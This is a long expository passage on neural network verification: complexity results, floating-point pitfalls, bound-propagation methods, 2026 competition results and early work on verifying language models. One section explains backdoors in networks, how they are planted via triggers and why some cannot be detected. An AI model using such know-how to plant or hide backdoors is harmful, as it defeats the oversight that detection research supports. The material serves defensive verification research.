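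Bournez and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete for tanh, sigmoid and most other common activation functions, even with only six units per layer. They start from a ReLU network with four units per layer and use two extra units to approximate each ReLU. The other units carry numbers forward almost unchanged by using a nearly straight part of the activation function. With tanh, for instance, 1,000 tanh(x/1,000) differs from x by less than a millionth for x between 0 and 1.

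### When a proof about real numbers fails

Computers usually run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result to a fixed number of binary digits, so the order of operations can change the final result. In the common 32-bit format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds to 16,777,216, so adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The standard file format for exchanging networks does not fix the order of operations, so the same file can produce different outputs on different machines.

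A property can hold in real arithmetic but fail in the program that runs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with SoftSign, an activation function that computes x/(|x| + 1). In real arithmetic, a larger input never gives a smaller output. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but the slightly larger input 15.00000286 gives a smaller output, about 0.93749994.

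The error comes from rounding in the denominator. Adding 1 to the second input should give 16.00000286, but the representable numbers just above 16 are about 0.0000019 apart, and the computer rounds up to 16.00000381. This makes the denominator slightly too large and the output too small.

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can exploit such errors to find inputs that break a robustness guarantee a verifier had proved for real numbers. The same errors can also invalidate counterexamples. Manino and colleagues translated networks from the annual verification competition into C programs and reran the known counterexamples. For 2 of the 208 violated properties, none of the counterexamples worked in the C version.

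One remedy is to verify the program that implements the network, using general software verifiers that can analyze C code, including its floating-point arithmetic. Manino and colleagues tested eight of these tools on 912 verification problems with known answers, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave the correct verdict on 11% of the problems and a wrong one on 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh made little difference.

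Manino and colleagues found the correct answers for some of the smallest networks by brute force. These networks have a single input, and only about two billion 32-bit numbers lie between −2 and 3, so a computer can try them all. Two such inputs would have about 4.6 × 10^18 combinations.

### Does limited precision make verification harder?

A fixed number format allows only finitely many inputs, but their number grows exponentially with the network's input dimension. The earlier result by Alsmann and colleagues that reachability stays NP-complete applies to quantized networks, whose weights, inputs and intermediate results all use a fixed-width format. An input that reaches the target is always a short proof of reachability, because each of its numbers has a fixed length. The reduction from 3-SAT also still works, because it only needs the constants 0, ½ and 1 and enough bits to count the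 clauses (eight are enough for 200 clauses).

Thomas Henzinger and colleagues had proved in 2021 that a version of the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes the whole polynomial hierarchy. The result seemed to show that quantization makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues found that the increase instead depends on combining two features of that version:

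- The property can refer to individual bits of the inputs and outputs, so it can describe sets that linear inequalities cannot.
- The number format is chosen separately from the network, and the problem gives its width as an ordinary number.

A format with a million bits takes only seven digits to specify. An input in that format can therefore be exponentially longer than the problem's description, and then it is not a short proof. This cannot happen if the network's weights are already written in the format. Alsmann and colleagues argue that it also cannot happen with linear properties, because any linear program that has a solution has a short one.

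| Number format | Linear properties | Bit-level properties |
|---|---|---|
| Already used by the network | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Chosen separately, fixed-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Chosen separately, floating-point | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

In fixed-point arithmetic, where the point is always in the same place, a polynomial amount of memory is enough even for very long numbers. As in column addition by hand, the algorithm reads all the numbers one bit at a time from the right, storing only the carries and a few other quantities. Floating-point addition first shifts one number to line it up with the other, and the shift may be too long for the algorithm to store the bits in between. Alsmann and colleagues therefore proved the same upper bound only for floating-point formats that limit the size of the shift.

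Common formats for neural networks have between 8 and 64 bits, so the first row of the table describes most networks in use.

### One change that works for every input

Some security questions, such as whether a network has a backdoor, combine "there is" with "for every". A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone has planted in a network, often by tampering with its training data. The network behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as a small, fixed patch of pixels in the corner of an image, and then it outputs a label the attacker chose. To detect the backdoor, we ask whether there is a patch such that, for every image containing it, the network outputs that label.

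In a September 2026 paper, Wurm proved that this question is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if each pixel in the patch has a finite list of possible values. The reduction uses a network that counts the satisfied clauses of a formula. This count is the score for the other label, and the score for the target label is the constant m − ½, where m is the number of clauses.

For example, suppose the formula is "(u or v) and (u or not v)" and the patch covers only the input for u. If u is 0, exactly one clause is true whatever v is, so the target label always wins by 1.5 to 1 and the patch u = 0 is a trigger. If u is 1, both clauses are true and the other label wins by 2 to 1.5. In general, a trigger exists exactly when some values for the variables in the patch make the rest of the formula impossible to satisfy.

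A robustness verifier can check one patch pattern at a time, but a patch of 10 × 10 black or white pixels has 2^100 possible patterns. Wurm's theorem implies that no complete method can work with only polynomially many calls to such a verifier, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

Letting the pixels take any value between black and white can change the answer. The formula "u or not u" is true for both values of u, so neither black nor white is a trigger in its network. But at u = ½, Wurm's network gives both literals the value 0, so the clause fails and the network outputs the target label. A search over shades of gray would therefore report a trigger that no black-or-white patch can reproduce. Wurm suggests that this may be why some detection tools reconstruct triggers that nobody planted. It is an open question whether the continuous version is also complete for the second level.

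Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a network can plant a backdoor that no efficient method can detect. Their result concerns networks made by a particular construction, while Wurm's concerns the worst case over all networks and needs no cryptographic assumption.

### Counting the alternations

A property that mentions several inputs is not necessarily harder to verify. A lender might need to prove that raising an applicant's income never lowers the credit score. This property compares two inputs, but it must hold for every such pair, so a verifier can place two copies of the network side by side and treat them as one network. Wurm shows that checking such a property is coNP-complete, like ordinary verification. Checking that the output never depends on a secret part of the input is also coNP-complete.

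The complexity can rise when a property's quantifiers alternate. Each ReLU with input z and output y satisfies "(z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z ≤ 0 and y = 0)", so a formula of about the same size as the network can describe everything the network computes. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1985 that deciding formulas of this kind with k alternating groups of quantifiers is complete for the kth level of the polynomial hierarchy. Checking a property with k such groups on a ReLU network is therefore no harder than that level.

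| Question | Quantifiers | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Is every output acceptable? | For every input | coNP-complete |
| Does raising one input never lower the output? | For every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does one patch force the same label on every input? | There is a patch, for every input | Complete for the second level |
| Can a small change alter the label of any input? | For every input, there is a change | Second level at most |

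Sontag's theorem applies only if the network multiplies the unknowns by constants, so it does not cover the earlier problem, where the weights are also unknown. If one unit outputs the unknown weight a and the next multiplies it by the unknown weight b, requiring the result to be 1 makes b equal 1/a. Equations of the forms ab = 1 and a + b = c can encode any system of polynomial equations. This makes finding a violation ∃ℝ-complete, and Wurm proved that the problem remains ∃ℝ-complete even if the allowed ranges for the weights shrink as the network grows.

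### Networks applied to their own output

A network that controls a vehicle chooses a new action many times a second, and each action affects the next input. If a ReLU network can also describe how the vehicle moves, the whole loop is one network that repeatedly receives its own output. Verifying safety then means determining whether any starting state leads to a dangerous state within T steps.

Bournez and colleagues proved that the answer depends on the limit on T, even for networks with four units per layer:

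- If T is at most polynomial in the size of the network, the problem is NP-complete. Joining T copies of the network end to end gives an ordinary network of polynomial size.
- If T can be any number written in ordinary digits, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP is like NP, except that checking a proof can take exponential time. A limit of a billion steps takes only ten digits to write, but a billion copies of the network would be far too many to join.
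- If there is no limit, the problem is undecidable.

NEXP is known to be larger than P, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the version with T written in ordinary digits. Unlike the earlier hardness results, this one does not depend on the assumption that P and NP are different.

The proof uses the four-input network mentioned earlier, which simulates a Turing machine. The machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and the network stores the tape on each side of the current cell as a fraction whose base-4 digits are all 1s or 3s. Suppose the right-hand number is 31/64, with digits 1, 3 and 3, and the left-hand number is 3/4, with the single digit 3. Moving one cell to the right moves the leading 1 from the right-hand number to the front of the left-hand number. The right-hand number becomes 4 × 31/64 − 1 = 15/16, and the left-hand number becomes 1/4 + (3/4) ÷ 4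 = 7/16.

The right-hand number also stores the machine's current state in its first few digits. A third number holds intermediate results. A fourth starts at 0 and becomes positive if the machine reads a digit other than 1 or 3, after which it can never return to 0. The target set requires the fourth number to be 0, so an invalid starting point cannot produce a false "yes".

If there is no limit on how many times the network is applied, a verifier could decide whether any given program halts, which no algorithm can do. This is true even if the verifier only has to check a single starting point. It is also true for a single fixed network that simulates a universal Turing machine, because that machine can run any program described on its tape. No algorithm can decide, for every starting point, whether repeatedly applying this network ever reaches the target.

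Undecidability depends on unlimited precision. A 32-bit floating-point number holds only about 12 base-4 digits, and a state made of four such numbers has at most 2^128 possible values. Every run must therefore eventually repeat a state, after which it can't reach anything new, so the question is decidable in principle.

Bournez and colleagues also expect the problem to be easier for networks that never increase the distance between two inputs, because such networks cannot keep bringing new digits to the front.

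### Transformers

Bournez and colleagues' theorem on smooth activations does not cover transformers, the architecture behind large language models. Transformers use attention, in which each position in a sequence takes a weighted average of information from other positions. The weights depend on the input, so the network multiplies unknown quantities together.

A transformer encoder computes an output from a whole input sequence. Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved in 2024 that for an idealized type of encoder, no algorithm can decide whether some input sequence makes the encoder accept. The sequence can have any length, so it can encode an arbitrarily long computation for the encoder to check. With fixed-width arithmetic the problem becomes decidable, but some versions are still NEXP-hard.

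If the length is limited too, there are only finitely many sequences to try. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a maximum length of 1,000, there are about 10^4,699 sequences.

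## How far do verifiers get on trained networks?

Verifiers settle many problems despite the worst-case results. In the 2026 verification competition, the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%, within time limits of about 20 seconds to 20 minutes per problem. The leading tools calculate bounds on a network's output and split the problem into cases when the bounds are too loose to settle it.

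### Interval bounds

The simplest bounds come from passing ranges of values through the network, as in the earlier example with |x₁ − x₂|. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the general rule. The lower bound of an affine map is the sum of each positive weight times the lowest value of its input, each negative weight times the highest value of its input, and the bias. The upper bound uses the highest values for positive weights and the lowest for negative ones. A ReLU never decreases, so applying it to both ends of a range gives the range of its output.

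The binary gadget from the 3-SAT reduction is a good test:

b(x) = ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(½ − x) − ½

If x is between 0 and 1, both x − ½ and ½ − x are between −½ and ½. Each ReLU then outputs a value between 0 and ½, so the interval method gives a range of −½ to ½ for b(x). The true range is −½ to 0. The computed upper bound is too high for the same reason as in the earlier example.

Splitting into two cases at x = ½ removes the error. If x is at most ½, the first ReLU outputs 0 and the second outputs a value between 0 and ½, so b(x) is between −½ and 0. The same bounds on b(x) hold if x is at least ½.

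With n gadgets, the sum b(x₁) + … + b(x_n) is never positive, but its interval bound is n/2. Splitting k of the inputs at ½ lowers the bound only to (n − k)/2, so proving that the sum is at most 0 requires splitting every input, which gives 2^n cases.

Cutting the box in other places doesn't help. If one of the smaller boxes contained two corners of the original box, some input would range from 0 to 1 and add ½ to the bound. Every other input would add at least 0, because its range would include 0 or 1, where b is 0. The bound would be at least ½, so each of the 2^n corners needs its own box. For 50 inputs, that is about 1.1 × 10^15 boxes, although a person can prove the property by looking at a single gadget.

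Interval bounds also get worse with depth, because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured this on handwritten-digit classifiers with 256 units per layer. Replacing some of the tighter bounds inside the network with interval bounds shifted the final bounds by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer network.

### Linear bounds

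Linear bounds keep track of how each unit depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input t ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, then

λt ≤ ReLU(t) ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l)

where the slope λ can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. A method called CROWN starts at the output and works backward, replacing each ReLU with one of these lines until the bound is an affine function of the network's inputs. The maximum of an affine function over a box is easy to calculate.

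In the binary gadget, both ReLUs have l = −½ and u = ½. The linear upper bounds are x/2 for the first ReLU and (1 − x)/2 for the second. They add up to ½, which proves that b(x) is at most 0 without splitting. With linear bounds, handling the sum of n gadgets takes one case instead of the 2^n needed with intervals.

Linear bounds take polynomial time, so they must fail on some other networks unless P equals NP. They fail, for example, on the network g for the unsatisfiable formula with all eight clauses on three variables. The property to verify is that g is at most 7.5. It holds because the maximum of g is 7, but linear bounds can't prove an upper bound below 8. At the midpoint of the box, only the binary gadgets' penalties keep g below 7.5, and the linear upper bound on each gadget is 0 everywhere, which removes those penalties.

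Splitting an input at ½ restores its penalty, because b(x) equals −x on the lower half and x − 1 on the upper half:

| Inputs split at ½ | Cases | Best linear bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8 |
| x₁ | 2 | 8 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 4 | 7.5 |
| x₁, x₂ and x₃ | 8 | 7 |

Four cases are therefore enough if the verifier chooses good slopes. In the case where x₁ and x₂ are both at most ½, the two clauses that matter are "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" and "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃". If their ReLUs both have slope λ, their gadgets add up to at most 2 − λ(1 − 2x₁ − 2x₂). The other six clause gadgets add at most 6, and the binary gadgets subtract x₁ + x₂. With λ = 0 or λ = 1, the total can still reach 8. With λ = ½, the inputs cancel and the total is exactly 7.5. A refinement called α-CROWN automatically adjusts the slopes step by step to tighten the bound.

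### Branch and bound

Branch and bound repeats this process for as long as necessary:

1. Calculate bounds for the whole input set. If they prove the property, stop.
2. Otherwise, split the problem in two, either by dividing an input's range or by assuming that a certain ReLU is on in one case and off in the other.
3. Calculate new bounds for each case, and discard the cases in which they prove the property.
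4. Split the remaining cases again, until none are left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network of two ReLUs:

- h₁ = ReLU(−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- y = −h₁ + h₂ − 1

The verifier must prove that y is at most 0 when x₁ is between −1 and 1 and x₂ is between −2 and 2. Its first bound, y ≤ 1, is too loose, so it splits on h₂. If h₂ is off, y is at most −1 and the property holds. If h₂ is on, x₁ + x₂ is at least 1, so the input of h₁ is at least 0.5 and h₁ is on too. With both ReLUs on, the network is affine and y = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 3, which is at most −0.5. Two ReLUs have four on/off patterns, but one split was enough because h₂ being on forced h₁ to be on.

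NeuralSAT also borrows a technique from satisfiability solvers. When a combination of ReLU states leads to a dead end, it stores that combination as a new clause and skips every later case that contains it. On one difficult benchmark, NeuralSAT verified 53% more problems with this technique and occasional restarts of the search than without them.

Better bounds and better choices of splits can shrink the search, but they probably can't keep it small for every network, because a finished search is a proof that a computer can check, and some true properties probably have no short proof.

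Modern tools also rely on graphics processors. An extension called β-CROWN builds the assumptions about ReLUs into the bound calculation, so the verifier doesn't have to solve a separate linear program for each case. According to Vorobyov and Ilyushin, a graphics processor can then bound up to hundreds of thousands of cases at once.

### The 2026 competition

Eleven teams entered 13 tools in the 2026 neural network verification competition (VNN-COMP). Seven teams completed the 2025 competition, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. The organizers scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and run all tools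 on equally priced cloud machines.

The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible score was 2,400. Ladner and colleagues give these totals for the four leading tools:

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

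α,β-CROWN combines the methods described above and has won every year since 2021. Vibecheck is new, and AI wrote most of it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came within 3% of the winner's score and had no wrong answers in the main track.

NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and nnenum gave 58, counting as wrong any reported violation without a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one, on a benchmark designed with counterexamples that standard searches are unlikely to find. On most benchmarks, nobody knows the correct answers in advance, so a tool loses points for a false "holds" verdict only if another tool finds a counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require a checkable proof for every "holds" verdict.

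### Networks built from 3-SAT formulas

The SAT ReLU benchmark tests verifiers on networks like those in the hardness proof. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, with 2 to 100 variables and up to five clauses per variable. He used a version of the earlier reduction to turn each formula into a network with one hidden layer of up to 700 ReLUs. One output measures whether the clauses are true, and another is used to exclude fractional inputs. Verifiers had about 100 seconds per formula.

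| Tool | Unsatisfiable formulas proved, of 50 | Satisfying inputs found, of 50 | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| CORA | 50 | 49 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 39 | 50 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 31 | 34 | 14 |
| nnenum | 3 | 28 | 0 |
| ACT | 1 | 50 | 0 |
| NNV, n2v | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 49 | 0 |
| Agate | 1 | 0 | 42 |

Four tools solved all 100 formulas, the largest of which have far too many assignments to try one by one.

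Further down, NNV and n2v found a satisfying input for every satisfiable formula but did not prove any of the others unsatisfiable. A search that follows the network's gradient toward higher outputs can find a satisfying input, but proving that none exists requires ruling out every possible input.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that uses linear bounds without splitting. These bounds cannot rule out the midpoint of the box as a counterexample for any formula, as with the eight-clause formula. SuperSimple's 31 correct verdicts on unsatisfiable formulas are therefore probably not sound proofs, and its 14 wrong answers are further evidence of this.

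The benchmark tests whether verifiers are correct and can handle small formulas of this kind. Ordinary satisfiability solvers easily solve random formulas with 100 variables, and the results don't show how the verifiers' running times would grow at 1,000 or 10,000 variables.

### Results on trained networks

The table shows how α,β-CROWN did on five benchmarks of trained networks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Proved | Violated | Settled |
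|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| VGG16 | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 80% |
| Challenging Certified Training | Not listed | 60 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |

Verifiers have improved most on ACAS Xu. The original verification runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, and α,β-CROWN needed about two seconds for many of them.

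The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16, an image classifier, has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, but α,β-CROWN proved all of its properties. Some allow only one pixel to change, while others allow small changes to all 150,528 input values. The benchmark has only 18 problems, so it gives little evidence of how often verification of VGG16 would succeed on other images or with larger changes.

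The choice of problems raises some of these percentages and lowers others. The CIFAR-100 benchmark leaves out the problems that CROWN could solve without splitting, so α,β-CROWN would probably settle more than 80% of an unfiltered set. The transformer benchmark also leaves out every problem for which a standard attack found a counterexample. The tool ACT earned full marks by answering "holds" for all 200 transformer problems, but no tool found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "holds" would have scored the same.

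The Challenging Certified Training benchmark uses networks trained to be easier to verify. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Of these 60,000 robustness queries, 2,994 timed out, using nearly 35 days of computing time. Kaulen then chose 60 problems of varying difficulty for the benchmark, including 18 that had timed out, so the 63.3% comes from a deliberately hard sample.

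Timeouts were much more common for some networks than for others. With changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, 6.6% of queries timed out for one CIFAR-10 classifier and 14.3% for a wider version. α,β-CROWN proved that the wider network classifies 60.3% of the images correctly and robustly. The true share could be as high as 74.6% if the network is also robust on every query that timed out.

### Verifiers without tuning

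Competitors see the benchmarks in advance and can adjust their tools to them. In *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, König (2025) instead ran eight complete verifiers with default settings on 79 image classifiers from earlier research. Each classifier had 100 robustness problems, in which each pixel could change by up to 0.012. The main experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time.

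At least one of the three verifiers that use graphics processors solved 92% of the problems for ReLU classifiers of handwritten digits. For ReLU classifiers of CIFAR-10 images, the share was 95%, but 2,262 of the 2,364 verdicts were violations. A high share of solved problems can therefore mean the networks are fragile and counterexamples are easy to find.

The tools also succeeded on different problems. Five verifiers that run on ordinary processors together solved 1,913 of the 2,500 digit problems, but only 42 were solved by all five. Networks with max pooling, a common layer that keeps the largest of several values, were particularly hard to verify. At least one graphics-processor tool solved 128 of the 400 digit problems with such layers, while the only ordinary-processor tool that supported them solved five.

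### Why this is consistent with NP-hardness

NP-hardness is about how difficulty grows with problem size, so it doesn't rule out solving every problem about the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have a fixed size. The SAT ReLU formulas come from a hard family, but they are small.

Many of the benchmark properties also cover small sets of inputs, on which most ReLUs may never switch. For example, if each coordinate of the input (0.8, 0.2) to the network for |x₁ − x₂| can change by up to 0.1, x₁ − x₂ stays between 0.4 and 0.8. The first ReLU is then always on and the second always off, so the network is affine on these inputs and a verifier has no ReLUs to split. If each coordinate can change by up to 0.4, x₁ − x₂ can be negative and both ReLUs can switch.

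A ReLU is unstable if it can switch within the input set. If k ReLUs are unstable, the verifier has to check at most 2^k patterns, or about a million when k is 20, however large the network is. In the networks from the 3-SAT reduction, every ReLU is unstable because each binary gadget switches in the middle of its input's range and each clause can be true or false.

The Relusplitter benchmark uses this effect deliberately. Its authors, Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University, take a network and a property and produce an equivalent network with more unstable ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to verify. For example, a ReLU that is always on outputs its input t. We can replace it with

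c + ReLU(t − c) − ReLU(c − t)

which also equals t, but if c lies inside t's range, both new ReLUs are unstable. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 problems in this benchmark, while SuperSimple solved 43%. Difficulty thus depends partly on how a network represents a function, not just on the function.

### Why scaling remains unsolved

For the same reason, a verifier that succeeds on small input sets may not succeed on larger ones. Allowing bigger changes to the input makes more ReLUs unstable and also loosens the bounds. If each additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases, a verifier given ten times as much computing time can handle only about three more unstable ReLUs.

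Some benchmark properties cover only a very small range of inputs. MetaRoom tests whether an image classifier for indoor robots gives the same label when the camera moves slightly. Three tools solved 99% of its problems, but the movements are on the order of a hundredth of a millimeter or a few ten-thousandths of a degree, much smaller than those of a real robot's camera.

Benchmark authors also simplify networks so that verifiers can handle them. The vision transformers have only two or three layers and use a simpler form of normalization than usual. An object-detection benchmark uses a version of the YOLOv2 network with its main part replaced by a much smaller one.

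Memory also limits verifiers. Vorobyov and Ilyushin point out that standard tools must fit a network's weights and all the coefficients of its linear bounds on one graphics processor. They split the weights across two processors, which reduced peak memory use by 34–39% on wide MLPs without changing the bounds. During branch and bound, however, the adjustable slopes took up more memory than the weights, so splitting the weights did not remove the main bottleneck.

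### Language models

Verifiers can't yet prove properties of a whole large language model. The closest competition benchmark, safeNLP, uses small classifiers whose input comes from a language model. The language model, Sentence-BERT, converts a sentence into a list of numbers, the list is reduced to 30 numbers, and a network with 128 ReLUs sorts the sentence into one of two classes. One classifier detects when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot.

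Each sentence has a box, the smallest one that contains the 30-number representations of generated variations with the same meaning. The verifier checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 problems, proving 418 properties and finding violations of 662. These verdicts cover the small classifier, not Sentence-BERT. A new paraphrase might land outside the box, and a counterexample inside it might not correspond to any sentence.

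Attention makes language models harder to verify because a verifier has to bound products and other nonlinear operations as well as activation functions. Small vision transformers are difficult for the same reason. Size alone doesn't explain the difficulty, since the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, has 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than VGG16.

Researchers have started with individual layers. Ladner and Althoff studied sparse autoencoders in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). These small networks translate a language model's internal state into a list of features that people can label. They proved bounds on how far an autoencoder's reconstruction can be from GPT-2's internal state when words in a sentence are replaced with synonyms. In an early layer, the bound on the error was typically below 1 in every coordinate. The bounds grew in later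 layers, and attacks also found larger errors there, so loose bounds were not the only cause.

Ladner and Althoff write that verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model", so they started from GPT-2's internal states instead of tracing the set of possible sentences through it from the beginning. For each layer, they took the states that altered sentences produced and verified the smallest convex set containing them. The guarantee holds for every state in that set, but another altered sentence could produce a state outside it.

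Bounds can become useless after a single layer of a language model. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested 480 queries about attention in GPT-2's second layer, with perturbations of size 0.001. CROWN certified 0.2% of them, while a method that tracks how the errors in different words depend on each other certified 47.9%.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) instead changes the model to make it easier to verify. It replaces one mechanism in GPT-2, which handles quotation marks, with a short symbolic program, then adjusts the rest of the model under constraints that keep it from bypassing the program. The resulting circuit has three connections, and a solver verified its behavior on a fixed set of 1,280 prompts, but the proof does not apply to the original GPT-2.

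NeuralSAT's developers are also working on language models. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper by Hai Duong, Thanh Le and ThanhVu Nguyen, whose subtitle describes it as a step toward an abstract domain for verifying large GPT models. An abstract domain is a way of representing sets of values, such as the intervals and linear bounds used for MLPs, so that a verifier can pass them through a network.

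## Can networks be built so that they are easy to verify?

The Relusplitter benchmark shows that a network can become harder to verify while still computing the same function. The reverse is also possible. On inputs between 0 and 1, the binary gadget b(x) from the 3-SAT reduction is never positive, but interval bounds show only that it is at most ½. One extra ReLU closes the gap:

b′(x) = −ReLU(½ − ReLU(x − ½) − ReLU(½ − x))

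The two inner ReLUs add up to at most ½, so the outer ReLU leaves its input unchanged and b′(x) = b(x). The interval method bounds their sum by 1 instead of ½, but the outer ReLU cuts off the error, so the resulting range of −½ to 0 is exact. Proving that the sum of n such gadgets is never positive now requires checking one case instead of 2^n.

### Accurate interval bounds for any continuous function

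Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved in 2020 that for any continuous function f on a box and any error δ, some ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the true minimum and maximum of f, on the whole box and on every smaller box inside it. In *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020), Zi Wang, Aws Albarghouthi, Gautam Prakriya and Somesh Jha extended the theorem to most common activation functions. A single point is a box of size zero, so ordinary universal approximation is a special case.

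A simplified version of the construction starts with a function f that is never negative and a grid so fine that f changes by less than δ over the width w of one cell:

1. For every box made of whole grid cells, build a bump that is 1 on the box and falls to 0 one cell width outside it. With one input and a box from p to q, the bump is ReLU(1 − ReLU((p − x)/w) − ReLU((x − q)/w)). With more inputs, the outer ReLU subtracts two such terms for each.
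2. For each of the levels δ, 2δ, 3δ and so on, add up the bumps for all boxes on which f stays at or above that level, and cap the sum at 1.
3. Add the capped sums and multiply by δ.

The output counts how many levels f has reached. To see why the interval bounds are accurate, take any box B. If f is at least δ above a level everywhere on B, that level's sum includes a bump for the smallest grid box around B. The bump's inner ReLUs are all off on B, so it outputs exactly 1. If f is more than δ below a level everywhere on B, that level's bumps are all more than a cell width from B and output exactly 0. The bounds are therefore wrong by at most 2δ.

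Bumps for single cells would not be enough. If B overlaps two cells, the interval method gives each cell's bump the range 0 to 1 and doesn't account for the fact that at least one of them is always on.

The network is enormous if there are many inputs. An input divided into ten cells has 55 possible ranges of whole cells, so d inputs give 55^d boxes. That is about 500 million for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network, and more than 10^1,364 for an image with 784 pixels.

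### Why small versions probably don't exist

Wang and colleagues also proved that building such networks is hard, even when starting from an ordinary network that computes the function. This follows from the 3-SAT network g, whose maximum is m if the formula is satisfiable and at most m − 1 if not. If a fast algorithm could turn g into a network with interval bounds accurate to within ¼, one pass of interval arithmetic would decide whether the formula is satisfiable.

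Unlimited construction time would probably not help, because the result would still be too large. To see this, let the network take the formula as an input too, with a bit c for each possible clause:

G(c, x) = b(x₁) + … + b(x_n) − the sum of ReLU(c − l₁ − l₂ − l₃) over all possible clauses

Clauses not in the formula have c = 0 and contribute nothing. For a fixed formula, the maximum of G over all x in the box is 0 if the formula is satisfiable and at most −1 if not. G needs only polynomially many ReLUs. If polynomial-size networks could match G and also have accurate interval bounds, those bounds would decide satisfiability for every formula of a given length, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse by the Karp–Lipton theorem.

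The argument applies to any family of networks with a fast verifier, not only those suited to interval bounds. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, every such family needs more than polynomial size to compute some functions that small ordinary MLPs can compute.

### The limits of relaxations

Depth matters for interval bounds. The function

f(x) = 1 − x + 2ReLU(x − 2) − 2ReLU(x − 4) + 2ReLU(x − 6) − …

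alternates between 1 and −1 at x = 0, 2, 4 and so on. Suppose that the sign of f is the predicted class and that each of these points can move by up to 0.1. The output then stays at least 0.9 away from 0. But each ReLU that has switched on stays on for all larger x, and the interval method adds up the possible changes of all of them. At x = 8 it can still prove that the output is at least 0.1. At x = 10, where f is −1, its upper bound is +0.1, so it can't prove that the output is negative.

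Mirman, Baader and Vechev showed that interval bounds have limits that no choice of weights can remove. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points 2 apart that interval bounds cannot prove any network with one hidden layer classifies correctly throughout that radius. They also proved that for any network of any depth that classifies even three points, some true property of those points cannot be proved with interval bounds. This is consistent with the bump construction, because its bounds have a small error and can miss properties that hold by a margin smaller than that error.

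Linear bounds are tighter but also have limits. In 2019 Hadi Salman and colleagues used 22 CPU-years of computation to find the best bounds that any method relaxing each ReLU separately could give for digit and photo classifiers. These bounds did little to narrow the gap between what faster methods could prove and what attacks could break. The researchers called this limit a convex relaxation barrier.

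Relaxing several ReLUs together can still give loose bounds. In the network for |x₁ − x₂|, the two ReLUs h₁ and h₂ are never both positive, so the possible pairs (h₁, h₂) form an L along the axes. The smallest convex set that contains the L is a triangle, which includes the point (½, ½). If the next layer computes the smaller of h₁ and h₂, the result is always 0, but a verifier that passes only a convex set to that layer cannot prove an upper bound below ½.

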